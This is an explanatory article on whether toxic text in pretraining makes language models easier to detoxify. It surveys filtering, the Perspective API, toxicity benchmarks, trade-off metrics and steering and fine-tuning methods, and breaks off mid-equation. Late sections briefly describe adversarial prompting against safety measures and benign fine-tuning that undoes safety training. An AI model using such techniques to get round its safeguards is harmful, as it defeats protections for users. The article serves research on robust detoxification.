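# Does toxic text in pretraining make language models easier to detoxify later?

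## What is toxicity filtering, and why might it backfire?

Toxicity filtering is a step in preparing a language model's training text. Developers use an automatic classifier to score how rude, hateful or abusive each document is, and delete those that score above a threshold. A language model learns to continue text the way its training text continues, so a model trained on fewer insults should write fewer of them, and experiments since 2020 have mostly confirmed this. But filtering also removes examples that help a model learn what an insult is. Developers nearly always train a model further after this first stage of training, partly to make it more polite, and that later training may work better if the model already has a clear internal representation of toxic language. If so, filtering could make a model harder to detoxify later.

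Toxicity in this sense refers to how text is worded, so a harmless film review full of swearing would score high, while polite instructions for building a weapon would score low. Toxicity and compliance with harmful requests are measured with different tests, and a method that reduces one may not reduce the other.

### Pretraining, base models and post-training

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining, the model processes billions of tokens of text, mostly from web pages and books. At every position, it assigns a probability to each token that could come next, and a program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next token slightly more likely. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. It hasn't been trained to follow instructions or behave safely, and if given the first half of an abusive forum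 post, it will often write an abusive second half.

The number that pretraining pushes down is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens it is

L = −(1/N) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really appeared at position t. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, reported a loss of 2.40 per token for their 1.4-billion-parameter model, which amounts to giving the right token a probability of about 9% on a (geometric) average. Blind guessing among the model's 32,000 possible tokens would give a loss above 10. Researchers also use the loss as a price tag. If it rises on ordinary text after someone has made a model less toxic, the model has become worse at language in general.

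Post-training is everything developers do after pretraining to change a base model's behaviour. In supervised fine-tuning, they continue the same kind of training on a much smaller set of examples that show the behaviour they want, such as courteous answers to questions. Preference optimisation instead uses comparisons between responses. Its most common form in this literature, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, while limiting how far the model drifts from a frozen copy of the original. Studies of toxicity also count lighter interventions as post-training, such as a prompt that asks for polite output or a change to the model's internal state as it writes. Any of these steps that makes the output less toxic is called detoxification.

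### Activations, directions and probes

That internal state consists of activations. As a model processes a token, each layer represents the token as a list of numbers, 2,048 of them in the model that Welbl and colleagues trained. We can treat this list as a point in a space with 2,048 dimensions. A direction in that space specifies which numbers to increase or decrease, and in what proportion. Many concepts correspond at least roughly to directions. For instance, activations for French text lie further along one direction than activations for English text, and toxic and non-toxic text may differ in a similar way.

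A linear probe is the usual way to check. Researchers collect the activations h that a model produces on texts with known labels, then fit a simple classifier on top,

p(toxic) = σ(w·h + b)

where w holds one weight per activation, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The model itself stays as it was. If so simple a classifier does well, the model's activations must already separate the two kinds of text, and the weights w give a direction along which they do so. As part of one detoxification method, Welbl and colleagues fitted a linear classifier of this kind to their model's activations. It reached an F1 score of 0.78 (a measure that combines misses and false alarms, with 1 as perfect), and the method used it to push the activations towards less toxic text during writing.

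### How the Perspective API scores toxicity

Nearly all of these studies get their toxicity scores from the Perspective API, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. In Perspective API's *How it Works*, Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably make someone leave the conversation. The service gives each text a toxicity score between 0 and 1, along with scores for attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. Most researchers call a text toxic if it scores 0.5 or above.

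The score is widely used, but researchers disagree about what it means. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, interpret it as a probability because Jigsaw had calibrated the model, and Welbl and colleagues do the same. On this interpretation, a text scored 0.7 is more likely to be toxic than one scored 0.5, but not necessarily more severely toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a reference set that was half toxic and half not, a mixture that no real corpus resembles. If 4 in 100 documents are truly toxic and the classifier otherwise behaves as it did on the reference set, then by Bayes's rule a text scored 0.7 has only about a 9% probability of being toxic.

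Human checks give more favorable results than this arithmetic. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 web documents by hand, they agreed with the service 88% of the time, though most of the documents were presumably harmless and easy to agree on. For text generated by GPT-2, agreement fell to 80%. Welbl and colleagues found that human raters disagreed with high scores more often after a model had been strongly detoxified, which is expected if truly toxic text becomes rare but false alarms do not. So low scores for a heavily detoxified model are more trustworthy than small differences between two such models.

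The classifier's scores also depend on the speaker's stated identity. *Automated moderation tool from Google*, by AlgorithmWatch, gives an example in which "As a Black woman, I agree with the previous comment" scored 32%, while the same sentence from a French man scored 3%. A filter built on such scores deletes harmless text by and about minorities along with the abuse. Hartmann and colleagues add that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit not mentioned in its published documentation. Where that limit applied, a long web page or a whole book was filtered based only on its opening lines.

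Jigsaw also retrained the model without announcing every change. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 rescoring of a standard set of prompts, in which a later version of the service labelled 49% fewer of them toxic. Scores from different years are therefore hard to compare. Nobody will be able to recompute them after 31 December 2026, when the service stops, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

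### The two prompt sets

That rescoring used the prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, the standard test of how readily a model produces toxic text. Gehman and colleagues took sentences from a large collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to and scored them for toxicity. They drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale, so toxic sentences were far more common in the sample than they are online. They then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. This gave them about 100,000 prompts, about 22,000 of which were toxic on their own.

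A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the Perspective API scores them all. *Expected maximum toxicity* is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. *Toxicity probability* is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or higher. GPT-2, a model from 2019, had a toxicity probability of 88% on toxic prompts and 48% on non-toxic ones. Because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count, a model whose continuations were toxic 2.6% of the time would reach 48% if every prompt carried the same risk.

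*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) covers abuse without swear words. It contains 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, about half of them hateful and half benign, and 98.2% have no profanity or slurs. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated the statements by giving the language model GPT-3 example sentences of the kind they wanted and collecting what it wrote next. For about 14,000 statements, they also used a toxicity classifier during generation to steer GPT-3 towards sentences the classifier would get wrong.

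Hartvigsen and colleagues built the dataset to train and test detectors. Later work on detoxification also uses its statements as prompts and scores what the model writes after them. But Hartvigsen and colleagues showed that sentences of this kind fool the Perspective API, so this scoring may miss continuations that are hateful but polite.

### How much text a filter removes

Gehman and colleagues found that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training corpus scored 0.5 or more for toxicity, compared with 2.1% in an open replica. Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining*, split a corpus of 339 billion tokens into samples of 2,000 tokens. They found that 4.14% of the samples reached that score, and nearly three quarters scored below 0.2. The toxic share varied widely by source, with 18% in one collection of books and 0.1% in descriptions of medical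 research grants.

A figure of about 4% is therefore a fair summary of several large corpora, but not all of them. Welbl and colleagues found only 0.6% in C4, a widely used cleaned-up scrape of the web whose makers had already deleted every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, used a version of C4 without that deletion, and a toxicity cut-off of 0.5 removed 24% of it. The word list can't explain the whole gap, because it would have removed 21% of their corpus, and even if all those pages had scored above 0.5, about 3.6% of the remainder would still have been toxic. Different versions of the classifier may explain some of the rest, and so may the unit of counting, since highly toxic documents in C4 are about two and a half times as long as average.

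A toxicity threshold doesn't mean the same thing in every corpus. A low threshold also removes a lot of harmless text. Welbl and colleagues kept 85% of the documents in C4 when they filtered at 0.2, but 22% when they filtered at 0.05.

### The trade-off that Longpre and colleagues found

Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each, small even for 2023, and varied their training data. Some models differed only in how strictly their data was filtered for toxicity. One used an inverse filter, which removed the roughly 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores.

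They then measured toxic generation, without further training, using RealToxicityPrompts and a set of prompts about gender, race and religion. To measure toxicity identification, they fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from three datasets, including ToxiGen, and tested how well it told toxic statements from harmless ones. The table below shows the results for C4. Its last two columns give the average change relative to the unfiltered model.

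| Filter on C4 | Corpus kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse (least toxic text removed) | 92% | 49.6% | +15.6% | +1.4% |
| None | 100% | 41.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Remove above 0.7 | 86% | 34.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Remove above 0.5 | 76% | 30.0% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Remove above 0.3 | 61% | 19.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |

As filtering became stricter, the models generated less toxic text but also got worse at identifying it. The losses in identification are much smaller than the gains in generation, and some may be noise. Longpre and colleagues trained each variant once. An unfiltered C4 model appears twice in their results, and on one identification test it scored 91.2 the first time and 93.1 the second, a gap as large as many of the measured losses. The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size, because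 identification also worsened step by step with stricter filtering of a second corpus, the Pile. The loss for C4 models at the strictest threshold is hard to dismiss. Their score on the hardest test, a set of hateful statements that people wrote to trick classifiers, fell from 84.2 to 75.6, though their score on ToxiGen barely changed.

Filtering also lowered scores on question answering unrelated to toxicity, by 2.0% on average at a threshold of 0.5. Longpre and colleagues note that the loss of training text may be enough to explain this drop. That loss cannot explain why the inverse filter, which also removed text, slightly improved toxicity identification.

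Faced with this trade-off, they advised developers to prioritize the ability to identify toxic text over reducing toxic generation during pretraining, since others were already finding ways to reduce toxic output later. Their experiments did not test that advice, because they measured toxic generation only in base models, which few people use without further training. An unfiltered model starts out more toxic, but its toxicity may also drop more during detoxification if that process draws on what the model has learned about toxic language. A 2025 experiment used models pretrained on increasing amounts of text from the forum 4chan to measure whether a filtered or unfiltered model writes less toxic text after the same post-training, and how much each model's other abilities suffer.

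## How can one tell that a model is easy to detoxify?

The 4chan experiment compares models that start at different levels of toxicity, so "easier to detoxify" can mean several things, and the same model can be easier in one sense and harder in another. The answer also depends on how researchers measure toxicity and damage to a model's other abilities.

### Measuring toxicity

Expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability, the two measures that come with RealToxicityPrompts, both depend on the worst of 25 continuations. Mean toxicity gives every continuation equal weight. If sᵢⱼ is the score of continuation j of prompt i, and there are P prompts with k continuations each, then

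mean toxicity = (1/Pk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

Some researchers also report the toxic fraction, the share of all continuations that score above 0.5. Suppose a model writes 25 continuations of one prompt, and 24 score 0.05 while one scores 0.9. The mean is 0.08 and the toxic fraction is 4%, but the maximum is 0.9, and the prompt counts fully towards toxicity probability. The mean is a better guide to what a typical user will see, while the maximum better indicates what will eventually turn up when millions of people use the model.

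Maximum toxicity scores rise with the number of samples. When Gehman and colleagues let GPT-2 write without a prompt, the expected maximum was 0.44 over 25 continuations and 0.65 over 100. The sampling temperature, which sets how randomly the model chooses each token, matters too. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, tested the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 twice on the same 1,199 prompts. Its average maximum was 0.59 with three continuations at a temperature of 0.1, and 0.91 with 25 continuations at a temperature of 1.0. Maxima from two papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same sampling settings.

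Welbl and colleagues found that automatic toxicity scores tended to agree better with human raters when the continuations were longer. They also found that 20 tokens can be too few to judge whether a text is toxic, and that a hard cut-off sometimes cuts a harmless word into something that looks like a swear word.

None of these measures shows whether a model complies with harmful requests. Researchers test that with the attack success rate, the fraction of harmful requests the model complies with. They use it, for instance, to judge models pretrained only on text that a safety classifier rated harmless.

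### Measuring the cost

Papers report the price of detoxification either as cross-entropy loss or as perplexity, which is the same quantity on another scale:

perplexity = e^L

A loss of 2.40 per token corresponds to a perplexity of about 11, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. A 0.1 rise in loss raises perplexity by about 10.5%.

It matters whose text the researchers use. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), who reported the 4chan experiment in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, measured how well each detoxified model predicted ordinary web text written by people. Saglam and Kalogerias instead had a larger model compute the perplexity of the detoxified model's own writing. That tests fluency, and a model that has lost other abilities can still pass by writing bland, repetitive text. The result also depends on which larger model does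 the grading. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, had a lower perplexity than Qwen3, with 4 billion, when each was graded by a larger model from its own family (3.54 against 4.28). When a Qwen model graded both, Llama's perplexity was higher (4.46 against 4.09).

Some papers also test models on an exam such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the results can point in a different direction from perplexity. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) applied an existing steering method to Google's Gemma 3 model, and the share of toxic continuations fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Perplexity on Wikipedia sentences improved slightly, from 16.06 to 15.88, which would suggest that detoxification did the model no harm. But the average probability that the model gave to the correct MMLU answer fell from 0.586 to 0.570. Wikipedia sentences are also unlikely to reveal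 the method's side effects, because it steers only when the text so far looks toxic. A model might write worse about abuse, in a news report or a court summary, without any change in its Wikipedia score.

### Four meanings of "easier"

One model may be easier to detoxify than another because the same treatment removes more of its toxicity or leaves it less toxic than the other. It may also be less toxic when detoxification has reduced both models' general abilities by the same amount. Or it may need less data or training to reach a chosen level of toxicity.

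These meanings can conflict. Suppose one model is pretrained on filtered text and another on unfiltered text. A researcher steers both at three strengths and measures mean toxicity, on a scale of 0 to 100, and loss on ordinary text. The numbers in this table are made up.

| Steering | Filtered model: toxicity | Filtered model: loss | Unfiltered model: toxicity | Unfiltered model: loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
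| Off | 30 | 2.50 | 50 | 2.50 |
| Weak | 25 | 2.54 | 35 | 2.52 |
| Medium | 20 | 2.60 | 24 | 2.55 |
| Strong | 16 | 2.70 | 12 | 2.65 |

Under medium steering, the unfiltered model's toxicity drops by 26 points and the filtered model's by 10, so the unfiltered model is easier to detoxify if we measure the size of the drop. If we measure final toxicity, the filtered model is easier, because it ends at 20 and the unfiltered model at 24. However, the filtered model's loss rises by 0.10, while the unfiltered model's rises by only 0.05. If the unfiltered model is steered harder, until its loss has also risen by 0.10, its toxicity falls to about 18. The unfiltered model is therefore easier to detoxify when we compare the two at the same rise in loss.

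Now suppose the researcher, instead of steering, fine-tunes both models on polite conversations until their toxicity reaches 20. The filtered model needs 2,000 examples, and the unfiltered model, which started out more toxic, needs 5,000. By this standard, the filtered model is again easier to detoxify.

The size of the drop in toxicity is the weakest of the four standards, because a model that starts out more toxic has more room to improve. Welbl and colleagues applied the same output filter to two models, one trained on the ordinary C4 corpus and the other on a strictly filtered version. The filter drew up to four continuations and returned the first that a separate classifier rated as almost certainly harmless, or the least toxic one if none qualified. On toxic prompts, expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.72 to 0.42 for the ordinary model and from 0.47 to 0.28 for the model trained on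 filtered data. The ordinary model had the larger drop but remained more toxic. In proportion, the drops were nearly the same, at 42% and 40%, so the ordinary model's larger drop seems to reflect little more than its higher starting point.

Comparing final toxicity levels at the same setting is fairer, but the same setting can affect models differently. A steering strength of 8 may change one model's activations a little and another's a lot, and the damage to their other abilities will differ accordingly. The amount of data or training needed to reach a target toxicity level matters to a team with few examples, though it depends on the target. Comparing toxicity at equal damage to other abilities is most useful for a developer who wants the least toxic model that is still good at everything else.

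### Reading a trade-off curve

Almost any model can reach a very low toxicity score if side effects are ignored. In *CausalDetox* (2026), doubling the steering strength on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model lowered its toxicity but raised perplexity from 13.25 to 14.53, and extreme strengths brought toxicity close to zero while sharply raising perplexity. A low final toxicity score is therefore weak evidence that a model is easy to detoxify unless the side effects are also measured.

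A trade-off curve plots a model's loss on the horizontal axis and its toxicity on the vertical axis, with one point for each steering strength and a line joining the points. Lower and further left is better. A vertical line compares models at the same loss, since it crosses each curve at the toxicity that model reaches there. In the invented example, a line at a loss of 2.60 crosses the filtered model's curve at a toxicity of 20 and the unfiltered model's at about 18. A horizontal line shows how much loss each model needs to reach the same toxicity.

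The figure of 18 is a linear interpolation between the medium and strong settings, because no invented run gave the unfiltered model a loss of 2.60. Real curves bend, so it is better to test another strength near the chosen loss than to interpolate.

The two curves also cross. At a loss of 2.52, the filtered model is at about 27 and the unfiltered model at 35, so a developer who can tolerate very little damage should prefer the filtered one. From about 2.55 onwards, the unfiltered model is ahead. A comparison at a single loss doesn't show this crossing, and its result depends on which loss is chosen. If one curve lies below the other throughout, the same model is ahead whichever loss is chosen.

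In the example, both models start with the same loss. Real models trained on different text usually don't, so they could be compared at the same final loss or at the same rise in loss from where each began. A developer deciding which model to release should look at the final loss, since it reflects the quality of what users get. Someone asking whether pretraining on toxic text makes detoxification itself easier should look at the rise.

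Fereidouni and colleagues compared steering methods this way, varying each method's strength and comparing methods under a fixed limit on lost capability. Without steering, 6.52% of Gemma 3's continuations were toxic. An existing method reduced this to 3.52%, and the same method with their addition reduced it to 0.48%. A study of pretraining data has to vary the model and keep the method fixed, rather than the reverse, but the curve is read the same way. Li and colleagues steered each of their models at three strengths and reported loss alongside toxicity, which gives a short curve per model. Their Perspective scores are on a scale of 0 to 100, and their main text doesn't specify whether these are means or maxima.

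### How a recent paper reports its results

Saglam and Kalogerias's paper, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, is a fairly careful example of current practice. Their method, TIDE, makes small random changes to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, scores the resulting continuations with the Perspective API, and shifts those numbers in the direction that lowers the score. It stops when the continuation scores below 0.5. They reran and rescored every rival method instead of copying old figures, and tested two of the rivals at several strengths. One of those two, reward-augmented decoding (RAD), uses a separately trained scorer to make toxic next words less likely.

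For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, one RAD setting happened to have almost the same perplexity as TIDE, so the two can be compared at matched cost:

| Measure | TIDE | RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of output | 5.21 | 5.19 |
| Average maximum toxicity | 0.184 | 0.194 |
| Mean toxicity | 0.164 | 0.150 |
| Prompts with at least one toxic continuation | 6.0% | 9.8% |

TIDE does better than RAD on two measures of toxicity and worse on the third, probably because of its stopping rule. It stops once a continuation scores below 0.5, the same threshold used to decide whether a prompt is toxic, and doesn't try to lower the score further. TIDE would look much better than RAD in a paper that reported only the last row, and worse in one that reported only the mean.

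TIDE also uses Perspective API scores while it runs, so a good final Perspective score is partly built in. Saglam and Kalogerias therefore graded the same continuations with Detoxify, an open-source classifier. TIDE still had lower average maximum toxicity, but for this model the gap was small, at 0.123 against 0.127. Base models trained on filtered text can have a similar advantage. If the Perspective API both filters the corpus and grades the model, the filter has already removed the kind of text that the grader penalises, including harmless text it misjudges, and has kept whatever the grader misses. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this arrangement rewards the tool's errors instead of catching them. A simple remedy is to add a second grader that had no part in the filtering.

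Noise can create an apparent difference between models. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, rescored old outputs from the 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark, and found 24 changes in the toxicity ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd because the grader had changed, though the model's text had not. They advise researchers to rescore everything they compare and to publish the date of scoring. Small prompt sets also add error. If about 10% of 1,199 prompts lead to toxic text, the true rate could easily be 1.7 percentage points higher or lower. Scoring more prompts doesn't remove the randomness of pretraining, since two runs on the same data with different random seeds produce different models. Li and colleagues trained two models for each mixture of data, which gives only a rough idea of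 how much results vary between runs.

### Does the improvement last?

Many users fine-tune a model further on harmless data, such as mathematics problems, and this can undo earlier safety training. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Qi and colleagues that fine-tuning can remove much of the effect of safety training even when users don't intend it to. They also cite evidence that preference optimisation bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but leaves them in place. A model that is easy to detoxify might therefore also be easy to make toxic again.

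To test this, researchers can measure toxicity in the base model, again after detoxification, and a third time after benign fine-tuning. The share of the improvement that survives is

(T_base − T_after) / (T_base − T_detoxified)

In the earlier example, fine-tuning on polite conversations brought both invented models to a toxicity of 20. If further training on mathematics problems raises the filtered model to 22 and the unfiltered model to 35, the filtered model has kept 80% of its improvement and the unfiltered model 50%, though their toxicity was the same before that training.

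The test needs a control, because fine-tuning can lower toxicity by itself. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic web text, its toxicity probability on toxic prompts fell from 88% to 59%. The control is a copy of the base model that has not been detoxified, fine-tuned on the same harmless data. With steering, the researcher can keep the old direction to test whether the original fix survives, or fit a new one to test whether the model is still easy to detoxify. The choice matters because fine-tuning shifts the activations that the old direction was meant for.

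Adversarial prompting is a harsher test, in which someone searches, often with an automated tool, for wording that gets past a model's safety measures. More tries usually make an attack more likely to succeed, so a fair comparison gives every model the same attack and the same number of tries, and includes the model without safety measures as a baseline. To find out whether detoxification holds, researchers should score the toxicity of what the model writes under attack. Li and colleagues instead sent 200 harmful requests to models pretrained with and without 4chan text, each with and without strong steering, and reported the attack success rate. Their result is evidence about compliance with harmful requests, but it doesn't show whether the lower toxicity would survive an attack designed to provoke abuse. Their main experiments also don't include a benign fine-tuning test.

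## Which detoxification methods rely on what the model knows about toxic language?

Toxic text in pretraining can make a model easier to detoxify only if the detoxification method uses what the model learned from that text. Steering does, because it needs activations that separate toxic from harmless text. A classifier that discards rude answers works the same way on any model and doesn't use what the model learned. Methods that rely on the model's own knowledge of toxicity should therefore benefit most from toxic pretraining data. "Knowledge" here means information in a model's activations or probabilities that some procedure can use.

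Saglam and Kalogerias instead sort 14 methods by what a user has to supply, such as retraining, a prompt template or an extra trained component. That suits an engineer choosing a method, but it groups a probe fitted to the model's own activations with a separately trained scorer, and only the probe depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

### Prompts and self-debiasing

The simplest method is to ask the model for non-toxic text. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues put a short paragraph in front of each prompt, beginning "Ensure all outputs are respectful, unbiased, and free from toxic content". A base model uses the paragraph only as context, so it raises the probability of words that would plausibly follow such a paragraph on a web page. This helps only if the model has learned which words are disrespectful.

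Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, prompted a model for toxic text, checked which words became more likely, and made those words less likely. They gave two reasons for not simply asking the model for non-toxic text. Language models of the time handled negation badly. Also, people tend to write "The following text is not racist" above text that someone might take for racist, so a model that has learned this habit may continue with such text.

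"Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing" first tested whether models could recognise toxic text. Each model was shown a passage and asked whether it contained, for example, a threat, and the test compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". It used 20,000 passages for each of six attributes, labelled by the Perspective API. The smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, did no better than chance on any attribute. GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion, averaged 72.7% accuracy, and Google's T5, with 11 billion, averaged 87.3%. None of the models had been trained for the task, so any ability to recognise toxic text came from pretraining.

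Their method, self-debiasing, computes the next-word probabilities twice. One pass uses the text x as it stands. The other uses x with a sentence in front announcing that it contains, for example, rude or disrespectful language. For each candidate word w, the method takes the difference

Δ(w) = p(w | x) − p(w | toxic announcement, x)

and then adjusts the original probability:

p̃(w) ∝ c(w) · p(w | x), where c(w) = 1 if Δ(w) ≥ 0, and c(w) = e^(λΔ(w)) if Δ(w) < 0

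The constant λ sets how strongly the method suppresses a word. Suppose an insult has a probability of 0.02 normally and 0.06 after the announcement. Then Δ is −0.04, and with λ at 50 the insult's probability is multiplied by e^(−2), or about 0.14, before all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. A word that the announcement doesn't make more likely keeps its full weight.

Schick and colleagues tried this on GPT-2 XL with 1,225 RealToxicityPrompts prompts that tend to draw toxic text from many models:

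| Strength λ | Toxic continuations | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 61.1% | 17.5 |
| 10 | 45.7% | 17.6 |
| 50 | 34.7% | 19.2 |
| 100 | 29.5% | 21.4 |

Human raters judged continuations of 100 of these prompts, with and without self-debiasing at the highest strength. They rated 39% of the ordinary continuations toxic and about 20% of the debiased ones. The Perspective API's figures were much higher, at 69% and 31%, but by both measures self-debiasing cut the share of toxic continuations roughly in half.

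If a model hasn't learned what rude language looks like, the announcement barely changes its predictions, so Δ stays near zero and self-debiasing does almost nothing. *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic* (2023) has some evidence of this. Its main method also compares a model's predictions with and without a prompt, and it beat all earlier methods on every GPT-2 model except the smallest, where it lost to FUDGE, which uses a separate classifier. The paper's explanation is that the smallest model couldn't make good use of the prompt. The test compared models of different sizes, though, and didn't vary how much toxic text they had seen.

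Decoding with toxicity tags belongs with these methods too, since the model learns what the tags mean during pretraining.

### Inference-time intervention

Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on activations instead of words. Li, Patel and colleagues designed it in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) to make models more truthful, and first author Kenneth Li later led the 4chan experiment. The team had noticed that LLaMA, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, often gave false answers although a probe on its activations could tell true answers from false ones. ITI is meant to close the gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's, which was about 40%. The same procedure works for toxicity with different labels.

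The method acts on attention heads, small units in each layer that each collect information from earlier tokens and add their own output to the model's internal state. It has five steps:

1. Run texts with known labels through the model and record every head's output at the last token.
2. Train one linear probe per head on four fifths of the texts, and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Keep the K heads with the most accurate probes and leave the others alone.
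4. For each of these heads, choose a direction θ that points from toxic towards non-toxic activations, and measure the standard deviation σ of the head's activations along it.
5. While the model writes, add the same shift to the head's output h at every token:

h′ = h + α · σ · θ

Here α is the steering strength. Multiplying by σ scales the shift to each head's usual variation, so a strength of 8 moves every chosen head's output by eight of its own standard deviations. ITI limits the damage from such a large shift by applying it to few heads. In the 4chan experiment, Li and colleagues steered 30 of their model's 384 heads, at strengths of 4, 8 and 12.

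The direction θ can come from the probe's weights or from the line between the average activations of the two groups of texts. In the original truthfulness tests, the line between the averages raised the model's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 30.5% to 42.3%, but it also raised cross-entropy loss on web text from 2.16 to 2.41. The probe's direction raised the score to only 34.8% and the loss to 2.21. A random direction raised the score to only 31.2%, so the gains didn't come from just disturbing the model. Shifting every head gave a score of only 35.4%, even at the best strength for that variant.

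Li, Patel and colleagues found that as few as 40 labelled examples were enough to locate the heads and directions. Forty examples are too few to teach a model what truth or an insult is, so most of that knowledge must already be in the activations. If a model represents toxicity poorly, its probes will be inaccurate, and the resulting shift will miss some of the toxicity and change other things.

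There is an older way to use such directions. Wang, Sudhakar and Ji (2021), in *Simple Text Detoxification by Identifying a Linear Toxic Subspace*, worked with BERT, a Google model that turns sentences into lists of numbers. They masked the most toxic words in a sentence one at a time until a classifier no longer rated it toxic, and took the difference between the original's numbers and the masked version's. Over many sentences, these differences gave a few main directions, V. They then subtracted each sentence's component along those directions:

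ŵ = w − ⟨w, V⟩V

where w is the sentence's list of numbers. Where ITI adds a fixed push, this subtraction removes whatever amount is there. Almost no toxic representations remained afterwards. However, Wang and colleagues tested this only with classifiers and deliberately left out text generation, so their result shows that toxicity can be isolated in a model's representations, but not that removing it makes a model write politely.

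More recent methods that rely on the model's knowledge of toxic language include SASA (2025) and the steering methods in CausalDetox and GAPS. SASA, one of the 14 methods in Saglam and Kalogerias's comparison, derives toxic and non-toxic subspaces from the model's own representations of text.

### Anti-experts and weight subtraction

Another group of methods trains a model on toxic text and then moves away from it. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on about 160,000 toxic online comments and another on 1.4 million harmless ones. They called these the anti-expert and the expert. A third, untouched model does the writing. At each token, all three produce a raw score for every word, and the method combines them:

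z̃ = z + α(z⁺ − z⁻)

where z comes from the writing model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert. In terms of probabilities, the method multiplies the writing model's probability for each word by (p⁺/p⁻)^α. Liu and colleagues set α to 2. A word with a probability of 1% under the expert and 4% under the anti-expert therefore gets one sixteenth of its former weight, before rescaling. To keep the text fluent, the method only considers words that the writing model already found fairly likely.

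They tested it on GPT-2 Large with 10,000 non-toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, using 25 continuations each:

| Method | Toxicity probability | Perplexity of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 25.5 |
| Further pretraining on non-toxic web text | 36.0% | 31.2 |
| Anti-expert only | 19.1% | 52.0 |
| Expert and anti-expert | 12.8% | 32.4 |

Human raters saw a smaller difference. They judged DExperts' text less toxic than GPT-2's only 10% more often than the reverse.

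The method needs little from the writing model. When Liu and colleagues applied the same two GPT-2 copies to Ada, a version of GPT-3 that they could reach only through OpenAI's API, toxicity probability fell from 51.5% to 11.1%. About 650 toxic and 650 nontoxic comments were enough to train an expert and anti-expert that matched the strongest earlier method in their comparison. So few comments may have sufficed because the copies' pretraining data already included toxic web text. But if the developer can choose those copies, filtering the writing model's pretraining data does not make the method less effective.

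Weight subtraction puts the knowledge into the model's parameters. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, which raised the share of toxic output from 4.8% to 57%. They then took the change in the weights and applied it in reverse:

τ = θ_toxic − θ_original

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

where θ now stands for all the model's weights and λ sets how far to go. The toxic share fell to 0.8%, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to 16.9. Fine-tuning on harmless comments did worse on both counts, at 1.8% and 17.2. With 1,000 generated texts per method, though, 0.8% against 1.8% is a difference of only ten texts. A random change of the same size had no effect. Training the model to predict toxic comments as badly as possible eliminated toxic output but destroyed its ability to write.

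Subtraction hasn't transferred well to a larger model, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) reports that subtraction couldn't lower toxicity much there without hurting performance on reasoning and general knowledge. The proposed explanation is that the weight change learned from toxic text overlaps with changes learned from unrelated text. The paper's method therefore compares the toxic change with those from seven other fine-tuned models, trained on texts such as physics books and Roman novels, and subtracts only the part unique to toxicity. So although the toxic examples come from outside the model, how cleanly subtraction works seems to depend partly on how separately the model stores toxicity.

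### Fine-tuning and DPO

Supervised fine-tuning uses knowledge of toxic language to choose the training examples. To compare this method with DExperts, Liu and colleagues used the Perspective API to pick the least toxic 2% of a web corpus, about 150,000 documents, and continued GPT-2's pretraining on them. The training data includes no examples labeled as toxic. The model becomes more likely to write like the chosen documents, which makes toxic words less likely only as a side effect.

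DPO does show the model what to avoid. For a prompt x with a polite continuation y₊ and a toxic one y₋, it minimises

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))])

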